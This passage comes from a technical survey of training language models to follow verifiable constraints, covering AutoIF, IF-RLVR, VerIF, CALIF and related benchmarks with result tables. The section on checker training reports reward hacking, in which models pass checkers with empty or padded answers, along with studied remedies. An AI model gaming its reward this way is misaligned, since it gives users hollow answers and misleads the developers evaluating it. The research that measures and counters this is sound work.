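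Training on the 26,000 checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The final mix used unchecked pairs instead. One possible reason for the small gain is that the checkers tested only the better answer in each pair. If the worse answer also met the constraints, the model learned nothing about them from that pair.

### AutoIF: a model writes the checkers

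A developer who wants constraints beyond IFEval's 25 templates needs a new checker for each one. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write the checkers too. Their method, AutoIF, has six steps:

1. People write a small set of constraints, and the model rewrites them into many new ones.
2. For each constraint, the model writes several checkers in Python and several test cases for them.
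3. A program runs every checker on every test case. It keeps the checkers that get more than half of the test cases right, and the test cases that more than half of the checkers get right.
4. The model translates each remaining checker back into a constraint in plain language. A second model compares this with the original, and AutoIF drops the constraint if the two contradict each other.
5. The model answers real users' requests with the constraint attached. An answer stays if it passes more than half of the checkers.
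6. The model rates from 1 to 10 how well the constraint, the request and the answer fit together, and AutoIF discards anything below 8. This removes combinations such as a news article in two words.

The remaining answers serve as SFT examples. For DPO, AutoIF pairs an answer that passes more than half of the checkers with one that passes none.

The voting in step 3 catches an error in a single checker but misses one that all the checkers share. Shared errors can arise when the same model writes both the checkers and the tests. For example, if the model counts a hyphenated word as two words, its checkers and test cases will agree on the wrong count.

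AutoIF discards most of the data it generates. Qwen2-72B produced 123,000 raw samples, which yielded 10,000 SFT examples and 4,000 DPO pairs. GPT-4 produced 210,000 samples, which yielded 25,000 SFT examples and 15,000 DPO pairs.

The choice of model to write the training data made a big difference to IFEval scores. Qwen2-7B started at 43.6% on the loose prompt-level metric. After SFT and DPO, it reached 46.6% with Qwen2-72B's data and 59.5% with GPT-4's. On FollowBench, which uses an LLM judge, it rose from 52.3 to 56.6 with Qwen2-72B's data and to 55.7 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's advantage seems limited to constraints that code can check.

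The evidence for the filters is weaker. Without any of them, the version trained on Qwen2-72B's data scored 2.2 points lower on IFEval and 2.6 points lower on FollowBench. A score near 45% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the IFEval difference could easily be chance, though scores fell on both benchmarks.

### Keeping only the answers that pass

A developer who has prompts and checkers can generate many answers and keep the correct ones, a method called *rejection sampling*. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took about 15,000 constraint prompts from Tülu 3's reinforcement learning data, which came without answers. They used Olmo 3 32B Thinking, which had already been trained against checkers on the same prompts, to write ten answers to each. After they removed incorrect answers and duplicates, 37,000 examples remained, about a quarter of the answers generated.

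After training on this data, the base model Olmo 3 7B scored at most 68.5% on IFEval. A network of the same design, trained from random weights without pretraining, scored 26.6%. Some of IFEval's constraints evidently require very little knowledge of language. For instance, any text without commas satisfies a ban on commas, even if it is gibberish.

Rejection sampling favours easy prompts because it keeps only correct answers, so a prompt that the model always gets wrong contributes no examples. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this when they gave five models prompts with up to five constraints. Llama 3 8B met every constraint in 6% of its answers, and Qwen 72B, the best of the five, did so in 26%. Among the fully correct answers, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and only 2% for prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so more models would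 not have helped much.

### IF-RLVR: the checker's verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and checkers, not example answers, so it can use prompts that no available model answers correctly. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3 included 14,973 constraint prompts and a similar number of mathematics problems. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by only 1.3 points.

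In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was over 20% higher than the share passed on a single attempt, so the model could already write many of the correct answers, and reinforcement learning could make it write them more often.

Pyatkin and colleagues extended the method and called it IF-RLVR. They build each prompt by attaching one or more constraints to a random request from Tülu 3's SFT data, and the maximum number of constraints varies between experiments. They take the constraints from IFEval's 25 templates and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new templates written for training and kept separate from IFBench's. They also fill the blanks in IFEval's templates from a wider range of values. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

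Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints to avoid combining them. An entry for "all lowercase", for example, would rule out "all capitals". Such a dictionary covers only conflicts between constraints, so it would not prevent a two-word limit from being added to a request for a news article.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is a weighted sum of the checkers' verdicts:

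$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$ let a developer make some constraints count for more than others. If both are always 1, the reward is the number of constraints met.

Suppose the prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe with at most 100 words, at least two mentions of cumin, and no commas. Four possible answers would earn these rewards:

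| Answer | At most 100 words | "Cumin" twice | No commas | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe of 95 words, cumin three times, no commas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same recipe with commas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recipe of 130 words, cumin twice, with commas | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Cumin cumin" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the developer doubled the weight of the word limit, the rewards would be 4, 3, 1 and 4.

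The training algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in most of Pyatkin and colleagues' runs. GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_k$ with the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and, in its standard form, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need that network.

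In the soup example, the mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. The good recipe and "Cumin cumin" both get +0.90, the recipe with commas gets −0.30, and the long one gets −1.51. Training therefore encourages "Cumin cumin" as strongly as the good recipe, which can lower response quality.

The sum gives partial credit, which helps with difficult prompts. If all 16 answers broke at least one of five constraints, an all-or-nothing reward would give each of them 0. Every reward would then equal the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt. With partial credit, the model can still learn that breaking one constraint is better than breaking three.

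### What IF-RLVR achieved

The main run started from Tülu 3 8B after DPO. It raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Pyatkin and colleagues also report results for five other starting points. Base models have no scores from before training because they lack the chat template that the test requires.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
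|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for Tülu 3. It uses the finished model's scores of 82.4 and 28.9 as the starting scores. It also reports an IFBench score of 45.9 after training, but the tables list that score for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

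In the main run, the gain on IFBench varied a lot between groups of constraints. The score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 for constraints on words and from 13.3 to 36.7 for constraints on sentences, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 for counting. IFTrain deliberately covers skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, but it shares no templates with IFBench, so at least part of what the model learned carried over to templates it had not trained on.

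These gains are far larger than the 1.3 points from Tülu 3's RLVR stage. IF-RLVR used several times as many constraint prompts, more templates, several constraints per prompt and a different algorithm. Pyatkin and colleagues tested some of these changes separately. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with a maximum of three, even though neither benchmark has that many in one prompt. More constraints give the model more practice per prompt and more ways for its 16 answers to differ in reward.

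Starting IF-RLVR from a base model gave slightly lower IFEval scores but higher IFBench scores than starting from a model that was already post-trained. The clearest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B, which was trained from that base model. After IF-RLVR, Llama 3.1 scored 54.1 on IFBench and Tülu 3 scored 44.6.

The base models' advantage may come entirely from reasoning before answering, rather than from skipping SFT and DPO. They used a special template that encouraged this reasoning, and could write up to 10,240 tokens, while the standard limit was 2,048. Xu and colleagues found that thinking can help considerably with IFBench's constraints. The base models also didn't become general assistants. Qwen2.5 7B solved only 15.3% of the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K.

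Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on multi-turn prompts like those in IFBench. The model trained only on these scored 34.7 on single-turn IFBench, compared with 45.9 after training on single-turn prompts. It also scored lower on the multi-turn version, at 68.6 compared with 71.7. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt gave the highest scores, 54.8 on single-turn and 72.9 on multi-turn prompts.

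### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The checkers can also label pairs for DPO, which is simpler and cheaper to run than reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether this works as well. From the five models' answers, they built 31,751 pairs in which the better answer met every constraint and the worse one broke at least one. They then trained Tülu 3 8B on the same prompts with either DPO or GRPO:

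| Starting checkpoint | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that GRPO consistently outperforms DPO. The evidence is strong on IFEval, where a gap of nine or ten points is at least four standard errors, but weak on IFBench. The IFBench gap between 29.3 and 30.6 is four prompts out of 300, and even the 3.4-point gap after SFT is smaller than one standard error of the difference.

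The table labels its scores "strict", but the paper also uses that word for this set of pairs. The scores may therefore use a different metric from Tülu 3's 81.1, which is a loose score, so they don't establish that DPO made the model worse.

GRPO's score of 30.6 on IFBench is also far below the 44.6 that the main run reached from the same checkpoint. The choice of prompts may be part of the reason. A pair exists only if at least one of the five models met every constraint, so the comparison leaves out the hardest prompts, which only reinforcement learning can use. The comparison therefore probably understates what GRPO can do.

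GRPO may benefit from learning from the model's own current answers, whereas these DPO pairs came from other models. AutoIF provides some evidence on this. Dong, Lu and colleagues compared DPO on a fixed set of pairs with DPO on fresh answers from the model in training, and any benefit from the fresh answers was small. Qwen2-7B's loose IFEval score rose from 44.7 to 46.6 with Qwen2-72B's data, but only from 59.3 to 59.5 with GPT-4's.

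### Adding a judge for what code cannot check

The methods described so far work only for constraints that a program can check. AutoIF discards a constraint if it can't find a working checker for it, so its training data leaves out constraints such as writing in a humorous tone. To train on both kinds, Peng and colleagues developed VerIF, which uses code to check "hard" constraints such as length and keywords, and an LLM judge for "soft" ones such as style.

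One dataset was built from 25,000 existing requests with answers. Llama 3.1 70B described features of each answer as constraints, and a script added a length limit based on the answer's actual length. Contradictions between constraints should be rare, because the original answer already meets them. The dataset has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft.

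The judge is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. It reads all the soft constraints at once and returns 1 if the answer meets every one of them, and 0 otherwise. The code does the same for the hard constraints, and the reward is the average of the two verdicts:

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{code}} + v_{\text{judge}}}{2}$$

The score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an answer that breaks one of five soft constraints does no better than one that breaks all five.

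Peng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with GRPO and compared four versions of the reward. The IFEval scores are strict and prompt-level. The CFBench benchmark covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
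| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score by almost ten points, even though code can check every constraint in IFEval. This is probably because the code-only reward ignored more than three quarters of the constraints in the training prompts. Peng and colleagues also counted format constraints as soft in this data, so the judge was grading some of the skills that IFEval tests.

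The VerIF paper concludes that checking only hard constraints with code is "suboptimal", which holds for its prompts but probably not in general. IF-RLVR used only code, on prompts whose constraints were all checkable, and reached 92.2 on IFEval, compared with 87.1 for VerIF on the loose metric. IF-RLVR started from a stronger checkpoint and trained on IFEval's own templates, so these scores don't show which reward is better. VerIF's clearest advantage is on CFBench, where training with code alone made the model slightly worse.

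Using the judge for everything came within three points of the full method on IFEval, a gap that could be due to chance. All the IFEval scores may also be a little too high, because Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint. A separate test gives stronger evidence for using code. The grader had to pick the better of two answers, where the worse one broke a constraint. Code was right 60.6% of the time on hard constraints, compared with 31.5% for QwQ-32B, but only 13.2% of the time on soft constraints, compared with 48.1% for QwQ-32B.

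The judge also takes a lot of compute. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs and about 180 seconds to judge each batch of 512 answers, which was roughly 80% of the training time. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. The smaller judge needs one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

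## Does training against the checkers make answers worse?

Training against the checkers usually makes answers worse when the checker's verdict is the only reward and the request is open-ended. The model learns to meet more constraints, but its answers become less substantial. Much of that loss seems avoidable, because models that are also rewarded for the answer itself lose far less quality, though they gain less on the benchmarks.

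### How an empty answer earns full marks

In the lentil soup example, IF-RLVR gave "Cumin cumin" the same reward as a proper recipe. Equal rewards don't explain why a model would drift towards the empty answer. The likely reason is that a longer answer has more chances to break a rule. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden comma, a 20-sentence answer passes 82% of the time and a two-sentence answer 98%. The short answer gets a higher reward on average, so training gradually favours it.

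A model can meet a minimum-length constraint by padding its answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its price per pot to maximise its daily profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords ("call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"), and at least six highlighted passages. Their model printed the five keywords in bold over and over, with no price or calculation. The repetition meets the length and keyword requirements, and each bold word counts as a highlighted passage.

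This is *reward hacking*: the model raises the measured reward without achieving what the developer wanted the reward to stand for.

### The first measurements, and a second reward

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the problem in their own main run, where Tülu 3 8B's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests with a single correct answer fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 in school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 in general knowledge. The decline was mostly in open-ended writing, whose quality the reward did nothing to preserve.

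They also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, showing it the prompts without their constraints. It gave the model higher ratings before IF-RLVR than after on both benchmarks.

Their remedy adds a reward model for general preferences. If $V$ is the checkers' reward for an answer and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

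The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. In the soup example, suppose the three real recipes score above 7 and "Cumin cumin" scores below. The reward rises from 3 to 4 for the good recipe, from 2 to 3 for the recipe with commas, and from 1 to 2 for the overlong one. It drops from 3 to 2.5 for "Cumin cumin". The group's mean is now 2.875, so training discourages the empty answer and mildly encourages the recipe with commas.

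| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After IF-RLVR with the preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The second reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it erased more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The remaining 4.5-point gain on IFBench amounts to 13 or 14 prompts out of 300, which could be chance.

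### Frontier models and OLMo 3

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models that people use. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's loose prompt-level score, and response quality with the average rating of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Frontier models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models they tested both with and without constraints answered well without them. Adding the constraint lowered quality, most of all in the models with the highest constraint scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is an extreme case. Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone, so its leaderboard can't show this drop in quality.

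Ai2 published OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing them shows the effect of that training more directly than comparing finished models from different companies, which can't isolate it. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later checkpoint met more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers.

On ordinary prompts the evidence is more mixed. Ettinger and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores for the same stages of the OLMo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning first:

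| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B after DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B after 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

The 32B model lost 9.5 points on AlpacaEval while its IFBench score doubled. AlpacaEval scores typically vary by about 1.2 points from run to run, so this is a real decline. The 7B model's score rose slightly, which could be noise.

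We also can't attribute all of the 32B model's drop in answer quality to the checkers, because constraint prompts made up only 29% of the reinforcement learning data. Most of the rest was mathematics and code, which could also change how a model writes. Another fifth of the data was general chat, where the reward was an LLM judge's rating of the answer. Answer quality on ordinary prompts fell even though this part of the training rewarded it directly.

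### The term the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. We can write the joint probability of the answer and the constraints in two ways:

$$p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by $p(c \mid x)$ gives the probability of an answer to the request with its constraints. Since $p(c \mid x)$ is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect which answer is best, and taking logarithms leaves

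$$\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x, c) = \arg\max_y \big[\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term depends on whether the answer meets the constraints, and IF-RLVR uses the checker's verdict for it. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, and nothing in IF-RLVR's reward corresponds to it. If the checker is exact, the first term is 0 for every answer that passes and minus infinity for every answer that fails. Passing answers should therefore be ranked by the second term. "Cumin cumin" is a very improbable reply to someone who wants a soup recipe, so it would rank below more probable answers that also pass.

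A model's probabilities can supply the missing term. Yoon and colleagues use the average log-likelihood per token under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The original Qwen3-1.7B assigned its own IFBench answers an average log-probability of −1.50 per token, and assigned the answers written after IF-RLVR training −5.91. The typical probability of a token therefore fell from about 22% to 0.3%, which means the trained model was writing text that the original model would hardly ever have produced in reply to the same request.

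Adding a bonus for likelihood does not fix the problem. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on the same model, the log-likelihood rose to −0.68, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than after plain IF-RLVR. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, most of it repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is very easy to predict. The derivation concerns only how probable an answer is, which is different from how good it is.

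### CALIF's three regions

CALIF ("calibrated likelihood for instruction following"), the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, therefore rewards a likelihood within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. Both answers get a likelihood score given the request alone. The score of the constrained answer, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and that of the unconstrained answer, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new answer meets, its reward is

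$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. An answer below the range gets no bonus because it may fit the request less well than the original model's answer did. An answer above the range gets no reward at all because it is suspiciously predictable. Occasionally $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, in which case there is no bonus region and only the upper limit applies.

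For the soup prompt, suppose that $\ell_0 = -1.5$ and $\ell_1 = -0.9$. The likelihoods below are invented:

| Answer | Constraints met | $\ell$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recipe | 3 of 3 | −1.2 | 1.10 |
| The same recipe with commas | 2 of 3 | −1.1 | 0.77 |
| "Cumin cumin" | 3 of 3 | −6.0 | 1.00 |
| "Add cumin to the soup." 15 times | 3 of 3 | −0.4 | 0 |

The empty answer still earns more than the recipe with commas, and its reward is above the group's mean of 0.72, so training would encourage it. The bonus matters more once most answers pass. If half the group earns 1.10 and the other half 1.00, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which turns a gap of 0.1 into scores of +1 and −1. This scaling probably explains why the size of the bonus made little difference when Yoon and colleagues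 tried values from 0.001 to 1. All of them improved constraint satisfaction while preserving quality.

They compared CALIF with IF-RLVR on five models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B after DPO. Both methods trained on the same 95,373 prompts, with up to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers on IFBench. The averages over the five models were:

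| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF maintained answer quality, but its gain in constraint satisfaction was only 43% of IF-RLVR's. Some of the other 57% of IF-RLVR's gain must have come from answers with little content, and some may have come from constraints that are hard to combine with a full answer. The averages can't separate the two. In direct comparisons of the two methods' answers, with the order swapped to cancel position bias, CALIF won 1,065, tied 213 and lost 222.

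Both bounds were necessary. For Qwen3-1.7B, the full method had a quality of 4.01. Removing the upper bound lowered it to 3.51, and removing the lower bound lowered it to 2.16, almost the same result as plain IF-RLVR.

A simpler alternative is to strengthen the KL penalty, a standard reinforcement learning term that discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. This should partly replace the missing term, since the original model rarely writes empty answers. But a penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's quality left its constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the 22.22 it started with. CALIF reached 28.78 at about the same quality.

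### Is the loss just the price of the constraint?

A good objection to much of this evidence is that the judge receives the request without the constraint and is instructed to reward depth and sufficient detail. A user who asks for a very short answer has chosen to give up depth, so the judge would penalise a model for following the user's instruction.

Some of IFBench's constraints make the problem obvious. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which would spoil nearly any summary. Another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and includes the instruction "do not answer the actual request!" A model that obeys deserves full marks, but this judge would give it close to the minimum. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts whose request and constraint conflict, but this template seems to create such a conflict.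 IFTrain has similar templates, so IF-RLVR sometimes rewards a model for not answering, which could encourage the habit.

The objection weakens the evidence from the frontier-model comparison, GPT-4.1's ratings and the OLMo 3 pairs. Meeting a constraint can itself make an answer worse, so a model that meets more constraints would write worse answers on average even if it never cheated. The objection doesn't apply to several other comparisons.

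The most direct comparison uses prompts on which a model passed the checker both before and after training. Because both answers met the constraint, the constraint alone can't explain a drop in quality between them. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points under IF-RLVR and rose by 0.01 under CALIF. One prompt asks for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the function in three sentences, which met the constraint and scored 7. After IF-RLVR, its whole answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

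On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and 0.28 under CALIF. This is weaker evidence because the answers from before training failed the constraints, so meeting them had not lowered their quality. CALIF also passed fewer prompts, perhaps those where it was easier to meet the constraints and still answer fully.

This problem doesn't affect the AlpacaEval results either, because AlpacaEval doesn't add checkable constraints to its requests. Tülu 3's drop from 33.5 to 21.3 must therefore come from a change in how the model answers in general.

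A third kind of evidence comes from benchmarks whose judges are given the constraints. Yoon and colleagues used three of these, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which break a prompt into a list of requirements and check the answer against each one. Across 45 scores, nine for each of the five models, CALIF improved on the original model in 40 and IF-RLVR in only 14. The gap is wide, although the scores aren't independent, since several summarise the same answers in different ways.

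ComplexBench also has a separate score for utility, meaning whether the answer is useful and factually right:

| Utility score | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

IF-RLVR lowered utility in all five models, but by less than a point in Qwen3-4B with thinking. That model also accounts for six of IF-RLVR's 14 improvements. A capable model that plans its answer may be able to satisfy both the user and the checker, and so be less likely to cheat. If so, these experiments overstate the danger for larger reasoning models. The frontier results are evidence against this, but they are also the most open to the objection.

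Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* that constraints can make answers worse even without training against checkers. They took mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had already solved, described features of its correct answer as five constraints, and asked again with those constraints added. The first answer already met the constraints, so they should not have made the tasks harder. The score is the share of tasks that the model still solved, so it doesn't depend on a judge that might favor long answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 91.4%. GPT-4.1 mini followed 90.9% of IFEval's instructions but solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks.

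Part of this drop comes from rewording the tasks rather than from the constraints. In a control experiment on mathematics, Qi and colleagues reworded the tasks to match the length of the constrained versions. The six models tested still solved about 95% of them, compared with 89% under constraints. Rewording alone therefore caused about half of the loss, though Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible. The rest does seem to come from the constraints, so IF-RLVR probably aggravates a weakness that models already have.

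### Other ways to protect the answer

Training against checkers can also improve answers in harmless ways. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark for scientific instructions, reports that reinforcement learning with verifiers raised Qwen3-8B's strict IFEval score from 435 to 450 out of 541 prompts. The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, so it must have failed 33 that the original had passed. Many of the new passes came from leaving out preambles and stopping in time, and the answers still did what the user wanted. These gains are small, and a model may pick up such easy improvements first and start giving emptier answers only under longer training.

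To rule out empty answers, *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds IntentCheck, in which an LLM judge decides whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer earns a reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and the ordinary checks. In the paper's example, a model asked for a blog post title in double angle brackets can satisfy the ordinary checker by printing "<<title>>", but IntentCheck should reject that answer.

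They also built *trip wires*, a set of prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder or repeating one word to reach a required length. A program counts how often the model takes these shortcuts. The count never enters the reward, so training does not reward the model for avoiding detection. When the reward came from scripts alone, the rate of hacked answers peaked at 65.7%. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking, as Yoon and colleagues also found. Trip wires only catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so the true rates may be higher.

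A version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of hacked answers. With IntentCheck, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average over 12 general benchmarks stayed level. With a weaker judge, the 7B model itself, the general average fell by 2.3 points.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a judge that gives a bonus instead of a veto. On Tülu 3 8B, a 30-billion-parameter judge led to higher response quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9 against 29.8). The judge had an advantage on quality because the evaluation used the same instructions that the judge was given during training. CALIF's main attraction is that it needs no second model, only one more pass of each answer through the frozen copy that training already keeps.

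Amazon's Rufus-Air is the most encouraging case but also the hardest to interpret. Chang and colleagues trained it on 14,000 prompts with constraints that code can check, and on 13,000 conversations in which an LLM judge checked requirements that code can't, such as whether a recipe respects an allergy the user mentioned earlier. An answer earned a reward only if it met every requirement. The model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench and from 67.9 to 71.1 on graduate-level science questions, and they saw no serious reward hacking.

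But science questions have correct answers, and IF-RLVR left scores on such questions mostly intact in Tülu 3 as well. Chang and colleagues did not publish preference scores from immediately before and after this stage. They report that the final answers became shorter and welcome this as a loss of padding. They may well be right, but short answers were also a symptom of hacking in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

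Rufus-Air's recipe also puts preference training last, after three further stages that teach the model to use tools. Preference training raised the model's creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 38.6 to 53.0. The later training barely lowered constraint satisfaction. The finished model scored 76.9 on IFBench, less than a point below its score right after the instruction-following stage.

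## How do these benchmarks serve as validation sets during training?

A benchmark that developers run during training works as a validation set. IFEval and IFBench help them choose synthetic data and checkpoints, decide when to stop training, and check whether training for another skill has damaged instruction following. For example, Amazon ran IFBench on Rufus-Air right after the instruction-following stage and again at the end, and found that the later stages had lowered the score by less than a point.

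Checkers suit validation during training because developers have to repeat the test so often. Comparing ten datasets at 15 checkpoints each takes 150 scores, which would cost about $1,500 in LLM judge fees on AlpacaEval. IFEval has no judge fees, though the model still has to generate 541 answers for each score. A checker also scores the same answer the same way every time, whereas a commercial LLM judge may change when its provider updates it. And because each result is tied to a known constraint, a developer can see that a checkpoint's answers meet word limits but fail letter-count constraints, and can add training data for letter counts.

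### What choosing by loss can cost

*Instruct-SkillMix*, where choosing by loss led to a much worse checkpoint than choosing by judged answers, also shows why the loss was so misleading. The developers trained Mistral 7B for 15 epochs on 4,000 synthetic examples and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They held back 100 further examples and used them in two ways. They computed the loss on the reference answers, and they had the model write its own answers to the same requests, which an LLM judge compared with the references. They kept the checkpoint from epoch 11, which had the highest win rate on these requests. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for length:

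| Epoch | Loss on held-out answers | Win rate on held-out requests | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

From epoch 2 to epoch 15, the loss nearly doubled, and so did the AlpacaEval score. The model gave a typical token of the reference answer a 31% chance after epoch 2 and an 11% chance after epoch 15. It had probably shifted more probability to its own phrasing, which makes another writer's words less likely even when its own answer is just as good. Stopping when the loss first rose would have ended training after epoch 3 and kept the checkpoint from epoch 2.

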